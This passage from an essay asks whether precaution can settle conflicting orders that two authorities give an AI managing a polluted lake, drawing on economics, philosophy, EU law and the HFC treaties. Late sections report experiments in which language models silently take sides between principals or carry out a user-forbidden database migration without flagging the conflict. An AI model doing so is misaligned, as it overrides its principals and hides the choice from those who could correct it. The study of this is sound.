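| Pollutant decays half as fast | 1.330 | 1.492 | Act now |
| Future harm is $0 or $40 instead of $10 or $30 | 1.330 | 0.824 | Wait |
| Society can reverse the policy and recover 90% of the cost | 0.726 | 0.824 | Act now |

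The case for acting now is stronger when the damage lasts longer or when people can recover most of what they spend. The third row is more surprising because the worst outcome is worse, yet the case for waiting is stronger. The average harm stays at $20, so acting now is worth as much as before. But if the harm turns out to be zero, a society that waited has avoided spending money for no benefit. Pindyck called this a "good news principle" because the value of waiting depends only on the outcome in which the pollution proves mild.

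In Pindyck's 1998 models, greater uncertainty always led to longer delay. That result depends on the assumption that none of the cost of a policy can be recovered, which Pindyck thought might be extreme. It also depends on an asymmetry in the models, where adopting a policy commits society permanently but waiting adds only a little more pollution at a time. According to *A remark on R.S. Pindyck*, the solution for environmental costs that rise with the square of pollution is incorrect, although the linear case holds.

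Other economists have found that the prospect of learning can cut either way, even without sunk costs. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, modelled a product that may prove toxic and whose residues build up over time. They asked whether people who expect better science should use less of it now ("act then learn") or carry on until the results arrive ("learn then act"). Expecting to learn has two opposite effects. It makes the future look brighter, because people will be able to adapt, and so encourages them to consume more today. But it also makes their future exposure to the risk less predictable, which encourages them to hold back. The second effect wins only if

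prudence > 2 × risk aversion

where prudence measures how strongly people save against future risks. In a common special case, this means that a standard measure of risk aversion must be below 1, and published estimates of it range from 0.1 to 100. When Gollier and colleagues added a rule that nobody could remove the residues faster than they decay, the rule itself did favour caution, as Arrow, Fisher and Henry had argued. For people with low prudence, though, the other effects could outweigh it. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* is more favourable to the original argument and concludes that it holds more widely than economists had recognised. It fails, however, when people are very unwilling to shift consumption from one period to another.

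Research on climate policy gives the clearest practical guidance. According to *Uncertainty over Uncertainty in Environmental Policy Adoption* (2023), the combined effect of uncertainty and the two kinds of irreversibility is ambiguous in general. According to *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026), waiting can be best if scientists learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, but early action is better if they learn slowly and the climate may soon pass a tipping point. With realistic numbers, irreversible damage usually outweighs the value of waiting, which supports a carbon tax soon. The AI at the lake would likewise have to compare how fast the science is improving with how fast the lake is dying.

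### How defenders of the reading answer

Fisher and Krutilla answer that lost ecosystems matter far more than sunk costs. A bad investment may ruin the investor, but it usually matters little to society, much as the death of one animal matters little to a species that can still breed. Losing an ecosystem is more like losing the last breeding pair. This is a strong reply when the choice is between losing money and losing nature, and it explains why the restraint reading has mostly worked against developers and polluters.

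It does not help much at the lake, where the permanent harm on both sides is ecological. Sunstein gives a similar example from American forests. An injunction against using a logging road might protect the surrounding forest, but it could also stop foresters from removing diseased trees and let an infection spread. Courts that otherwise favoured injunctions made an exception for such cases. Sunstein thinks regulators must then assess how likely and how large the irreversible losses are on each side. This seems right, but it removes the restraint reading's main advantage as a tiebreaker, which was that the AI did not need those estimates.

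A better defence is to look for a reversible measure. The last row of Pindyck's example shows that being able to recover the cost can turn a case for waiting into a case for acting. If the lake lacks oxygen, the AI might run air pumps that an operator can switch off, assuming that both authorities allow it. The least irreversible option would then be to act. But the measure has to be reversible, not just small. Pindyck also modelled gradual cuts in emissions and found that uncertainty still delayed them, because each small cut was permanent. A small dose of iron acetate would be permanent too, although a trial in one bay might teach the scientists enough to justify it.

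Defenders also have to accept that flexibility is sometimes bad. Sunstein notes that regulators may want to bind themselves against lobbying or their own short-sightedness, as Ulysses had himself tied to the mast because he knew he would choose badly once he heard the Sirens. The ordinary precautionary principle, he suggests, may work as such a commitment. An AI that keeps the question of the lake open also gives both authorities a reason to keep pressing their case. Sunstein also warns that the burden of keeping an option open may fall mostly on those least able to bear it, who at a dying lake might be the people who live by fishing there.

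## The view that precaution cannot choose, only govern how the choice is made

The protective and restraint readings differ about the lake, but on both, precaution favours one of the two directives. Sceptics deny that it favours either. Some would drop the principle altogether, while others would keep it as a set of duties about how people reach a decision.

### The paralysis argument

Sunstein (2002), in *The Paralyzing Principle*, accepted weak versions of the principle, such as the Rio Declaration's, but attacked a strong one. The strong version requires regulators to act whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the costs are high. The risk has to be scientifically plausible, but that is a low bar. Sunstein argued that almost every course of action, including doing nothing, carries some plausible risk of harm, so the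 strong version forbids them. He objected that the principle "leads in no direction at all", rather than that it gives bad advice.

Many of Sunstein's examples set safety against money or medical progress, but some have environmental risks on both sides. A ban on nuclear power may lead a country to burn more coal. A strict limit on arsenic in tap water may make the water so expensive that people turn to private wells, which contain high levels of arsenic. The lake is a similar case, since treating it and leaving it alone both threaten wildlife.

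Sunstein thought the principle seems helpful only because people look at some hazards and overlook the rest. For example, they notice losses from a new activity more than the benefits of allowing it, and they assume nature is benign. Two authorities may also overlook hazards, but for legal reasons. If one has a mandate for the lake and the other for the land animals, each can find the precautionary choice obvious. An AI that receives both directives has to consider both hazards, so it faces the contradiction that each authority can avoid.

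According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Randall replied that Sunstein had attacked an unusual version of the principle. Sunstein's argument assumes that any risk triggers the principle and that the risks of action and inaction are usually about equal. The first assumption is false of most official texts, which apply the principle only to serious threats.

Even with a threshold, Steel points out in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, the contradiction returns whenever the side effects of a precaution also cross the threshold. Steel also rejects the philosopher Per Sandin's suggestion that the principle should apply only to the danger that stands out in a given context. On Sandin's view, a doctor who prescribes antibiotics before surgery is taking a precaution against infection, and the spread of resistant bacteria is a separate matter. Steel sees no justification for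 ignoring a plausible and significant harm. At the lake, Sandin's suggestion would let each authority win in its own context.

The second assumption is more important for a tiebreaker. Defenders argue from history that the two risks are seldom equal. Steel examined cases in which critics had accused regulators of too much precaution and found that the regulators had often done nothing. When they did act, their measures were mostly mild and fairly easy to reverse, such as a warning label on products containing saccharin. Garnett and Parsons (2017), in *Multi-Case Review of the Application of the Precautionary Principle*, cite another study, which examined 88 alleged false alarms and concluded that all but four were real risks or still undecided.

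This is a good answer to someone who opposes precautionary regulation in general, but a much weaker defence of a tiebreaker, because an AI needs a tiebreaker only when the two risks look about equal. Randall regards such cases as exceptional, yet they are the only ones in which the AI would use the rule. Steel's history also concerns a specific bias towards delay, which arises when an influential party stands to gain in the short term and the harm is uncertain or distant. Nobody at the lake has that motive, so the history gives no reason to favour either authority.

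### Peterson's incoherence argument

In 2006 the philosopher Martin Peterson made a more formal objection, arguing that precautionary decision rules conflict with reasonable conditions on rational choice. Boyer-Kassem (2017) sets out the premises in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* Peterson calls an outcome "fatal" if it is bad enough to trigger the principle. Under his precautionary premise, if two acts could lead to equally bad fatal outcomes and neither chance is negligible, the decision-maker should prefer the less likely one to do so, provided the difference in likelihood is large enough.

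Peterson then adds a trade-off condition, which he calls Archimedean. If a worse nonfatal outcome becomes more likely at the expense of a better one, some non-negligible fall in the chance of a fatal outcome must exactly compensate. The other two premises are standard in decision theory. Nobody should prefer an act whose outcomes are no better in any state of the world, and a decision-maker must be able to rank all the acts consistently. Peterson proved that the four premises cannot all hold.

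Most of the conflict is between precaution and trade-offs. Suppose two treatments could each leave a lake clear, murky or dead. The second is more likely to make the water clear, but also noticeably more likely to kill the lake. If trade-offs are allowed, there are some odds at which the AI may choose the second treatment. Under the precautionary premise, it must always choose the first, however much more likely the second is to make the water clear.

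Randall replies that Peterson assumed ideal conditions, in which people can list every outcome, rank them all and compare their likelihoods. Ordinary risk management works well in those conditions, whereas the precautionary principle is meant for cases where they do not hold. Boyer-Kassem makes a similar point. He also argues that anyone who thinks some outcomes are too bad to trade against ordinary benefits has already rejected the Archimedean condition, so the contradiction is no surprise. Finally, he thinks Peterson misstated precaution by comparing only the most likely fatal outcome of each act. At a leaking nuclear plant, for example, one repair might kill the team in a single scenario, while another might kill it in several scenarios that are each less likely but together more likely. Peterson's premise favours the second repair, even though it is more dangerous.

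Stewart (2024), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, rebuilt the argument to meet most of these objections and still reached the contradiction. This version of the second theorem drops the two standard premises and allows some likelihoods and values to be incomparable. The trade-off condition now requires only one pair of acts in which the act more likely to end in catastrophe is still acceptable. Each act has a single catastrophic outcome, so the nuclear plant example no longer seems to apply.

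Defenders can still escape it by refusing every such trade-off. *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* notes that people may conclude from results of this kind either that the principle is irrational or that its defenders should reject the conditions that conflict with it. Refusing to trade is easier to defend when the lesser good is profit than when it is the health of a herd. At the lake, refusing could mean that no amount of harm to animals below the catastrophic level would count against a small improvement in the lake's chances.

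Stewart instead suggests applying the two kinds of reasoning in sequence. The decision-maker first keeps every option that has the highest expected value on at least one reasonable view of the probabilities, then uses a cautious rule to choose among those options. This makes precaution a tiebreaker in the strict sense. Adding iron acetate could have the highest expected value for someone who expects it to work, and holding off could have the highest for someone who doubts it. If both views were reasonable, both options would reach the second stage. But the AI would still need a particular cautious rule, and the protective and restraint readings give different ones.

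### Steel's tests

Steel thinks the principle can guide action if people build each version carefully. He starts from the Rio Declaration's idea that uncertainty does not excuse inaction against serious threats, which he calls the meta-precautionary principle. Sunstein considers this trivial, because no reasonable person demands complete certainty. Steel answers that it limits which decision rules people may use. For instance, cost-benefit analysis needs numerical probabilities, so nobody should rely on it alone when these are unavailable.

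A usable version of the principle must also fill the three blanks in Randall's formula, for threat, evidence and remedy. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* explains that Steel lets these elements vary from case to case but requires every version to pass two tests. The consistency test requires that a version not recommend against the measure it recommends. The efficiency test requires people to choose the least costly of the measures that pass the first test.

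To construct a version of the precautionary principle, Steel first picks a safety target and counts any failure to meet it as the relevant harm. He then chooses the lowest standard of evidence that gives consistent advice. His main example is climate policy. Unchecked climate change could severely harm many millions of people, which he regards as catastrophic. An effective carbon tax might reduce the world's economic output by an estimated 1–3.5% by 2050, but he doesn't consider that loss catastrophic. A version that guards against catastrophe therefore supports the tax without also opposing it.

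In the lake example, the consistency test can eliminate one directive, both or neither, depending on the target and the standard of evidence. The scientists in Hansson's example agree about the harm to the land animals but not about the lake. The results below are inferences from Steel's tests, and they assume that the harm to the animals would last and that no species is in danger of extinction.

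| Harm that triggers the principle | Evidence required | Directive to add iron acetate | Directive not to add it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death of an ecosystem | Plausible suspicion | Passes | Eliminated |
| Any lasting harm to wildlife | Plausible suspicion | Eliminated | Eliminated |
| Any lasting harm to wildlife | Scientific consensus | Eliminated | Passes |
| Extinction of a species | Plausible suspicion | Not eliminated | Not eliminated |

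In the first row, only the death of the lake counts, so the principle supports the treatment and opposes the ban. In the second, both harms count, and the result is Sunstein's paralysis. Steel then raises the standard of evidence until the contradiction disappears. In the third row, only the harm to the animals is well enough established to count, so the wildlife agency wins. The water authority could fairly object that it lost because the science about the lake is uncertain, which sounds like the excuse that the meta-principle forbids. If the evidence for both harms were equally strong, a higher standard would exclude both, and the principle would support neither directive. It also supports neither in the fourth row, where neither harm is serious enough.

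The efficiency test helps when two directives would achieve the same target. Suppose one authority wants to save the lake with air pumps and another wants to save it by diverting a stream. If the AI can do only one, and neither would cause a harm serious enough to trigger the principle, it should choose the cheaper option, though this settles the tie on cost.

So Steel's tests can settle a conflict once somebody has chosen the safety target. But each authority's mandate already implies a target, so an AI that adopted the water authority's target would have decided most of the dispute before running any test. The review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews also criticizes Steel for using words such as "catastrophic" without defining them or explaining how to compare different kinds of catastrophe. Climate change is clearly more catastrophic than a modest carbon tax, but it may be hard to say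 whether the slow death of a lake is worse than the poisoning of the animals around it.

### The procedural duties in EU law

European Union law avoids some of this difficulty by giving the principle a smaller role. In *Geoengineering, the Precautionary Principle, and the Search For Climate Safety*, Davies and Vinders (2025) explain how the principle would apply to research on deliberately altering the climate, where going ahead and refusing both carry serious risks. The principle usually applies when the existing situation is safe and a new product might not be. Nobody has yet applied it in EU law to a case with serious risks on both sides, but Davies and Vinders find no legal or logical barrier to doing so. In their account, the principle mainly requires officials to be well informed before they decide which risks to accept.

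EU law, unlike Trouwborst's account, requires the grounds for concern to be scientific. Once such grounds exist, officials must survey existing knowledge as completely as they can, including the risks of every option. The European Commission's 2000 guidance refers to the risks of "action and inaction". Davies and Vinders criticise the Commission's expert report on geoengineering for examining only one side. The survey should also cover how people are likely to respond. For example, successfully treating a lake polluted by farms might make farmers less willing to reduce their pollution.

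Measures must also be proportionate, so officials have to ask whether they could manage a risk without banning the activity that causes it. This duty could help the AI at the lake. If the danger to the land animals comes from drinking the water, a temporary fence and clean troughs might make the treatment acceptable to both authorities. The protective and restraint readings both start from the directives as given, so neither would necessarily lead the AI to look for that solution.

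Finally, precautionary decisions are provisional, and officials must review them as science and circumstances change. Davies and Vinders conclude that trying to settle geoengineering policy permanently would be irrational and unlawful. The duty to review may favour restraint, because officials could later reverse a decision to wait, if the lake had survived, but could not undo a dose already given.

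The officials still have to choose. EU courts treat measuring risk as a scientific matter and accepting it as a political one, so the principle often justifies caution but rarely compels it. The EU treaties limit officials' freedom by requiring a high level of environmental protection, and officials may not dismiss a very serious environmental risk for economic reasons alone. However, both authorities at the lake have environmental reasons, so the second limit would probably not exclude either directive. Davies and Vinders expect officials to have even more freedom when action and inaction are both risky, so officials would have the least legal direction in the cases most like a tie.

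The Commission's guidance does suggest that officials may assume the worst case when data are inadequate, but it also warns that combining such assumptions exaggerates the real risk. That exaggeration at least errs towards safety when there is only one hazard, but between two authorities it would favour the one that describes its hazard more alarmingly, as the protective reading can.

### How EU institutions have applied the principle

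Guidance on procedure is only useful if institutions follow it. To find out whether they do, Garnett and Parsons searched the EU's legal database for documents that mention the precautionary principle and selected fifteen: four directives, four regulations, three regulatory decisions and four court cases between member states and the Commission. For each, they recorded how severe the possible harm was, how much evidence the institution required, and what action it took, including any provision for review. They placed each case on a scale from weak precaution, which requires firm evidence and aims to manage the risk, to strong precaution, which accepts thin evidence, tends towards bans and often makes the proponent prove that an activity is safe.

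Garnett and Parsons rated three of the eight pieces of legislation as strong, three as moderate and two as weak, and the severity of the harm did not explain the differences. They classed the possible harm as severe in both the directive on releasing genetically modified organisms and the directive on offshore oil and gas safety. But the first requires proof of safety through field tests before a product reaches the market, while the second requires operators to reduce risk only until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

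The seven decisions and judgments were more consistent, partly because the courts followed precedent. Five applied the principle weakly, and in most of them the institution rejected a national restriction for lack of evidence. The clearest exception was the ban on exports of British beef during the BSE (mad cow disease) epidemic. Nobody had proved that the disease could pass to people, but the court upheld the ban because the consequences might be so severe.

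Garnett and Parsons concluded that legislators had not followed the Commission's guidance consistently and that the courts had come closer to doing so. They also found that some of the laws called for a review when new evidence appeared, but that none of the cases gave guidance on how much evidence would justify one or who had to produce it. An AI that waited at the lake for better science would need to know both, since otherwise its provisional decision could last indefinitely.

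The study provides only limited evidence about environmental conflicts. Garnett and Parsons chose the cases for what they might reveal, so the proportions do not describe EU law as a whole. None of the court cases was purely environmental, and most of the disputes were about whether to restrict a product. The pesticide company Syngenta funded the work, though Garnett and Parsons say the views are their own. Even so, the results give reason to doubt that a shared procedure will lead different institutions to similar decisions.

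### When the procedure ends in a tie

Sandin also questions whether the procedural reading leaves much of a principle. Once precaution means consulting widely, gathering evidence and acting proportionately, it becomes hard to distinguish from the ordinary rules of good administration. Supporters of the procedural reading can reply that decision-makers often neglect those rules, and that a duty to examine both sides would have real effects. At the lake, it might lead to the fence and troughs, or reveal that one authority's fears have no scientific basis.

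The AI could survey the evidence, consult both authorities, search for gentler measures and set a date for review, and still find the two directives equally well supported. EU law leaves the remaining choice to officials, who can make a political judgement about which risk to accept. But the AI's operators told it to settle the conflict by precaution, and on the procedural reading it has already done everything precaution requires.

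The procedure also takes time, and the AI adds no iron acetate in the meantime, so the wildlife agency gets what it wants by default. The operators could set a deadline, but they would also have to tell the AI which directive to follow if the deadline passed without an answer.

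## Whether precaution can decide which authority an AI should obey

Which directive the AI should follow after the deadline is partly a question of law. Two public bodies have given it incompatible orders, and it needs to know which one it has a duty to obey. The precautionary principle is for people who don't know enough about the world, and it wasn't designed to resolve conflicts of legal authority. Collecting more water samples, for example, would not help the AI determine whether the water authority outranks the wildlife agency.

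### Doubt about facts and doubt about law

Stoppani distinguishes the precautionary principle, which deals with scientific uncertainty, from *in dubio pro natura*, which deals with legal uncertainty. She writes that legal uncertainty can arise when a word has more than one meaning, when a rule's scope or threshold is unclear, or when a treaty is silent on the point. It can also arise when separate rules on the same subject contradict each other, leaving doubt about which applies. The AI's two directives fit this last case best.

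Sanabria-Rangel (2024), in *The in dubio pro natura principle in the light of scientific evidence*, makes much the same distinction. On this account, someone with two conflicting interpretations of the law should prefer the more protective one, even if the science is settled. Precaution applies when the science is unsettled, and it involves balancing the interests at stake.

Doubt about the science and doubt about which authority to obey can exist separately. Suppose scientists established that iron acetate would save the lake and kill a third of the deer that drink there. No scientific doubt would remain, but the directives would still conflict, and an instruction to settle the conflict by precaution would not help the AI. Or suppose a court ruled that the water authority was in charge. The AI would know whom to obey but still not know whether the treatment would work.

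Stoppani accepts that the boundary is less clear in practice, because doubt about the scope of a legal duty may depend on doubt about the cause of the harm. Her example is PT Kallista Alam, in which the Indonesian government sued a palm-oil company over peatland fires. Both the precautionary principle and the maxim could apply to the uncertainty about causation in that case.

Something similar could happen at the lake if the water authority may order treatment only when pollution threatens a lake, and nobody knows whether pollution is killing this one. It would then be unclear whether the authority has the power to act. Precaution might help, since the AI could reason that this uncertainty should not stop the authority. But if the wildlife agency may intervene only against "significant" harm, the same reasoning would let it act when the harm might not be significant. Precaution would widen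 both mandates and leave the conflict unresolved.

Sanabria-Rangel's scheme leads to a further complication. It reserves the maxim for cases where the evidence is strong and one state controls the risk, such as a mining project that needs the state's permission. The lake has weak evidence and two responsible bodies, so it seems to call for precaution even though the orders themselves raise a legal question. (Sanabria-Rangel was thinking of responsibility that many states share, as with climate change, so applying the scheme to two agencies stretches it.)

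### Rules that come before any tiebreaker

Lawyers have older methods for resolving conflicting orders, and the AI should try them before turning to precaution. Some conflicts disappear on a closer reading. *A decision-support system applied to Law* (2026) gives the example of an EU provision that permits the processing of sensitive personal data only under certain conditions. The provision implies a general ban that seems to contradict the permission, but the permission is an exception, so it overrides the ban when those conditions hold. The wildlife agency's order might likewise contain an exception for emergencies. The AI should also check whether each directive is a command. If the water authority has only permitted the treatment, the AI can comply with both bodies by not treating the lake.

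If the conflict is real, the AI has to check that each body has the power to give its order. A wildlife agency whose mandate covers only hunting may have no say over lake chemistry. Authority is less obvious when two levels of government share a field. In the EU, the principle of subsidiarity allows the Union to act in such fields only if member states cannot achieve the aim well enough themselves. Winter (2002), in *Principles of Environmental Protection*, argued that judging whether national measures are adequate requires comparing them with the EU alternative, using criteria such as cross-border effects and benefits of scale. This test shows which level should make a rule, but it gives an AI little help once both levels have validly made one.

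If both bodies have acted within their powers, three maxims may rank their orders. A higher law prevails over a lower one (*lex superior*), a specific law over a general one (*lex specialis*), and a later law over an earlier one (*lex posterior*). These maxims are harder to apply than they look. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) points out that a consumer protection act displaces a general trade act only if someone involved is a consumer, so an AI has to establish the facts before it can tell whether the specific law applies. It must then consider rank, date and specificity together.

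The maxims can also conflict. *XAI-LAW* (2026), which presents a program that models Italian criminal law, describes a 2022 ruling from a court in Bari that clashed with an earlier one from the Court of Cassation. The Bari ruling is newer, but the Court of Cassation is the higher court, so the maxims about date and rank favor different rulings. The program reports a contradiction instead of choosing between them. Lawyers can often rank the maxims themselves, though no ranking covers every case. They usually hold, for example, that a later general law leaves an earlier special one in force.

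Environmental law sometimes lets one authority be stricter than another. Article 193 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union allows member states to keep or introduce "more stringent protective measures" than EU environmental legislation requires. The measures must be compatible with the treaties, and the state must notify the European Commission of them. If an EU law sets a minimum standard for lakes and a national law sets a higher one, an AI that meets the national standard obeys both. For pairs of laws like this, the existing legal rule is something close to the protective reading.

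The clause can help even when both sides have environmental aims. The Italian region of Puglia banned commercial wind turbines from sites in the EU's network of protected habitats, and wind-power companies argued that the ban conflicted with EU laws promoting renewable energy. In 2011 the EU's Court of Justice held that EU law allowed such a ban as a stricter form of nature protection, if it was proportionate and did not discriminate. The court did not have to decide whether birds matter more than the climate, because it took the EU's habitat laws as the starting point and the ban was plainly stricter than those.

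An AI at the lake could copy this method only if it knew which body of law to start from. The water authority and the wildlife agency may each have issued a directive that goes beyond the minimum in the legislation for its field.

These rules can therefore all fail to break a tie. Suppose parliament created both bodies in a single statute, with one chapter on lakes and another on wild animals. The mandates then have the same rank and date, each is specific in its own field, and no clause lets one body overrule the other. An agency usually cannot repeal another agency's order just by issuing its own later, so a week's gap between the two directives would probably not settle the conflict either.

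Such ties are probably rare, and a court or a minister could still settle them. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026), a paper on legal search software, has the software show the legal status that authorities have recorded for a norm, and leaves detecting conflicts between norms to legal curators and authoritative bodies. An AI that can dose a lake has even more reason than a search tool to leave such conflicts to them.

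Winter's work suggests a deeper reason why precaution cannot replace a court here. Following the German legal philosopher Robert Alexy, Winter distinguishes rules, which apply in full or not at all, from principles, which people should fulfil as far as possible. If two rules conflict, a higher rule makes one of them invalid or inapplicable, whereas a judge balances conflicting principles. In one German case, a television film about a murder set freedom of the press against the convict's privacy. The court ruled for the convict because the media had already covered the crime widely, so suppressing the film would restrict the press only slightly, while showing it would seriously harm the convict.

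The two directives are like rules, because the AI cannot partly obey a ban. Precaution is a principle, so on this account it can inform how a judge balances competing aims but cannot by itself invalidate either directive. Winter gives environmental principles limited priority by requiring anyone who defends a competing aim, such as free trade, to prove that their aim would suffer the more serious damage. This could break a tie between an environmental agency and a trade ministry. At the lake, neither body bears the burden of proof, because both rely on the same environmental principles.

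### Gases that one treaty encouraged and another restricted

Governments faced a similar conflict over hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), gases that cool refrigerators and air conditioners. The 1987 Montreal Protocol requires states to phase out chlorofluorocarbons and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. HFCs do almost no damage to ozone, so manufacturers adopted them as substitutes, and the protocol's fund for developing countries paid for some of the conversions. But HFCs are powerful greenhouse gases. Over a century, a tonne of the common refrigerant HFC-134a warms the planet more than a thousand times as much as a tonne of carbon dioxide. The 1997 Kyoto Protocol therefore included HFCs among the gases whose combined emissions rich countries had to limit.

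The precautionary principle could not have settled which of the two regimes to follow, because both call for precaution. The preamble to the Montreal Protocol refers to "precautionary measures", and under the climate treaty, parties should take such measures against the causes of climate change. The principle is also meant for cases of scientific doubt, and there was little here, since chemists knew that HFCs trapped heat but did not deplete the ozone layer.

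The rules for conflicting laws helped only a little. The climate treaty covers greenhouse gases that the Montreal Protocol does not control, so HFCs fell under it. The two sets of duties did not legally conflict, because a country could meet both by cooling its refrigerators with ammonia or hydrocarbons, or by using HFCs and cutting its other emissions. Developing countries had no Kyoto limits. Countries could therefore comply with both treaties while the use of HFCs kept growing, partly because of the ozone treaty's success.

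In 2009 Micronesia and Mauritius proposed phasing down HFCs under the Montreal Protocol, and the United States, Canada and Mexico soon made a similar proposal. India and several other countries argued for years that HFCs belonged under the climate treaty because they do not harm ozone. The parties settled this dispute over authority through negotiation, and in October 2016, in Kigali, Rwanda, they amended the Montreal Protocol to cut the production and consumption of HFCs by 80–85%. Most rich countries have until 2036, and developing countries have until 2045 or 2047. The amendment expressly leaves HFCs subject to duties under the climate treaty.

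The parties changed one of the treaties so that a country could serve both aims, without asking which treaty was more protective. This was a better result than any tiebreaker could have produced, but it took seven years and required negotiators with the power to change the treaty. The AI at the lake can suggest a compromise to the two authorities but cannot adopt one for them.

### Whether the AI would be choosing its own master

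Under the protective reading, an AI should follow the more protective directive when authorities disagree. Critics could object that this lets the AI choose which authority to obey, and that an authority's power over the AI should depend on the mandate lawmakers gave it rather than on how much it demands.

Authorities would soon learn to take advantage of an AI that obeys the stricter order. Suppose an AI controls a dam, and one agency orders it to release at least 10 cubic metres of water per second for fish, while another orders 12 for a wetland downstream. The AI releases 12. The fisheries agency has lost control of the dam, so next season it orders 14, and the wetland agency replies with 16, though neither has learned anything new about fish or wetlands. An authority may not have to make any factual claim to raise its demand, whereas it would have to defend one if it exaggerated a threat.

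The restraint reading can be steered in a different way. If the AI always takes the least irreversible action, any body that can issue a ban has close to a veto over permanent measures, and outsiders might exploit this too. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models tells them to be wary of unverified messages that claim to come from a more trusted source, but less wary if the message asks for more caution. For example, a model could follow a message telling it not to swear, whoever had sent it. This is sensible for swearing, but at the lake a forged order to stop the treatment would also look cautious, and it might suit a company that did not want anyone studying the water. However, the constitution also warns that being unhelpful is never "trivially 'safe'".

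OpenAI has a more general reason for not letting its models decide whom to obey on the merits. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one its models should pursue autonomously. The models should follow a chain of command made up of the Model Spec and instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec in October 2026, with faithfulness to human intent as its foundation. An AI that obeyed whichever authority did most for nature would be treating environmental protection as its own goal, which OpenAI wants to avoid.

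But a chain of command does not help when two authorities have the same rank. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the commentator thezvi, summarises the 2025 Model Spec's rule for that case as preferring explicit instructions to implicit ones, then later instructions to earlier ones. This works well when one user changes their mind. Between two agencies, it would favour whichever gave the latest order, so the water authority could win by reissuing its own.

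Defenders of the protective reading can reply that deferring to the less protective authority is also a choice. If the AI leaves the lake alone, it has obeyed the wildlife agency. People who wanted no environmental protection could just as easily exploit a rule that favoured the smaller demand. Defenders can add that the AI has not decided for itself whom to obey, because its operators told it to use precaution.

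The first part of this reply is right, but it shows only that the AI needs some rule, not that the rule should depend on what each authority demands. The operators could instead name an official to decide, or specify which agency prevails in which season, and neither authority would then gain by demanding more. The second part does not solve the problem, because the operators of a dam or a dosing machine usually lack the power to rank two public authorities.

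A more modest version of the protective reading, modelled on Article 193, would be harder to exploit. Under that article, a member state can be stricter than the EU, but it has to notify the Commission and keep its measure compatible with the treaties. An AI could similarly give weight to a more protective directive only if the authority had published its reasons and stayed within its mandate. In the dam example, the fisheries agency would then have to explain why fish that needed 10 cubic metres last year need 14 now.

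### How AI systems handle conflicting duties

Much of the research on AI and conflicting laws concerns which jurisdiction's law applies. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work on designing AI systems to follow legal rules and methods, treats this choice as a design decision. The relevant law could be that of the place where the system operates, where its servers are, where its developer, deployer or user is based, or where the people it affects live. For a lake on a border, these could be six different places. The paper leaves open whether legislators, courts, developers or users should decide. It suggests that AI designers could learn from the law's "meta-rules" for resolving conflicts, because the documents that now guide AI systems don't settle hard questions about which rule or value comes first.

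Some experimental evidence also shows what current systems do when nobody has ranked their instructions. In *Silent Arbitration*, Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026) gave five small and mid-sized language models pairs of opposing roles with equal authority, such as buyer and seller or helpful and cautious. The models acknowledged a conflict 72% of the time when asked directly whether the two roles were compatible, but in only 22% of their answers when simply doing a task. They took one side in 45% of answers and offered a compromise in 30%, though 35% of the compromises still leaned one way. How they leaned varied with the pair of roles. In the buyer and seller tests, 48% of answers favoured the buyer and 14% the seller.

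Pandey (2026), in *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents*, ran tests closer to the dispute at the lake. Three models received a stored record of a user's wishes and a developer's written procedure, with nothing to show which took priority. In some scenarios the procedure required an action the user had forbidden, such as migrating a database. GPT-OSS-20B held back in 72% of these runs, while Llama-3.3-70B went ahead in 97%. Which authority an AI obeyed could therefore depend on the model its operators had chosen. Across all the tests, the model did not mention the contradiction to anyone in 89% of runs.

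Pandey then added a sentence giving the developer's procedure absolute precedence. That sentence did not mention safety or irreversible actions, but the share of runs in which GPT-OSS-20B took the forbidden action rose from 28% to 90%. The operators' sentence about precaution might have an equally large effect on an environmental AI, and they would have to test the system to find out in which direction. Ranking the two authorities might not be enough either. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) tested 41 conflicts between a system-level instruction and a user's, where the system-level instruction should prevail. It did so in 10% to 96% of cases, depending on the model.

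The models in Lee's and Pandey's experiments are much weaker than the best ones of late 2026, and none of the tests involved legal mandates, so the percentages may not carry over. The silence is still worrying, because if an AI settles a dispute between two agencies without telling them, they can't correct it. The Italian program's approach of reporting contradictions is better. Kolt and colleagues point to a similar idea in the law of agency, which governs people who act for others. An agent sometimes has a duty to ask the principal, the person giving the instructions, for clarification.

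Researchers offer less guidance for cases where nobody answers. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026), a review of the field, lists conflicts among several principals as a problem for future work. It mentions formal proposals that draw on social choice theory, which studies ways of combining people's preferences, and on mechanism design, which studies how to write rules that people have no reason to game. Mechanism design seems more useful against an agency that keeps raising its demands.

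Pandey does propose a default: follow the instruction that forbids an irreversible action, because people can usually recover from a delay. This is the restraint reading in another setting. In *Moral Rebel Agents*, Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo (2026) describe a design that leads to a similar rule in a different way. They built simulated rescue vehicles, each ordered to save a particular person. In one example, a vehicle that aims for the best overall result turns aside to rescue someone else and reaches its assigned victim too late. A "dutiful" vehicle detours only if it can still complete its original task.

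That vehicle has one user and one assignment, so it never has to choose between two authorities. But an AI at the lake could apply the vehicle's test by asking whether obeying one directive now would leave it able to obey the other later. Like the restraint reading, this test favours the wildlife agency as long as action on the lake can be delayed.

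## Which choice is cautious, worked through for a dying lake

The wildlife agency wins under tests like these because leaving the lake alone counts as the cautious choice. But decision theorists define caution in more than one way, and the two best-known definitions lead to different choices for this lake. *Maximin* means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. *Minimax regret* means choosing the option whose largest shortfall from the best available choice is smallest. Stewart counts both as precautionary rules, so either could serve as the cautious second stage of Stewart's procedure.

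Sandin notes that people often explain the precautionary principle with the proverb "better safe than sorry". The proverb doesn't settle whether maximin or minimax regret is right, because maximin is roughly a rule for being safe and minimax regret is a rule for not being sorry.

### The values and the two answers

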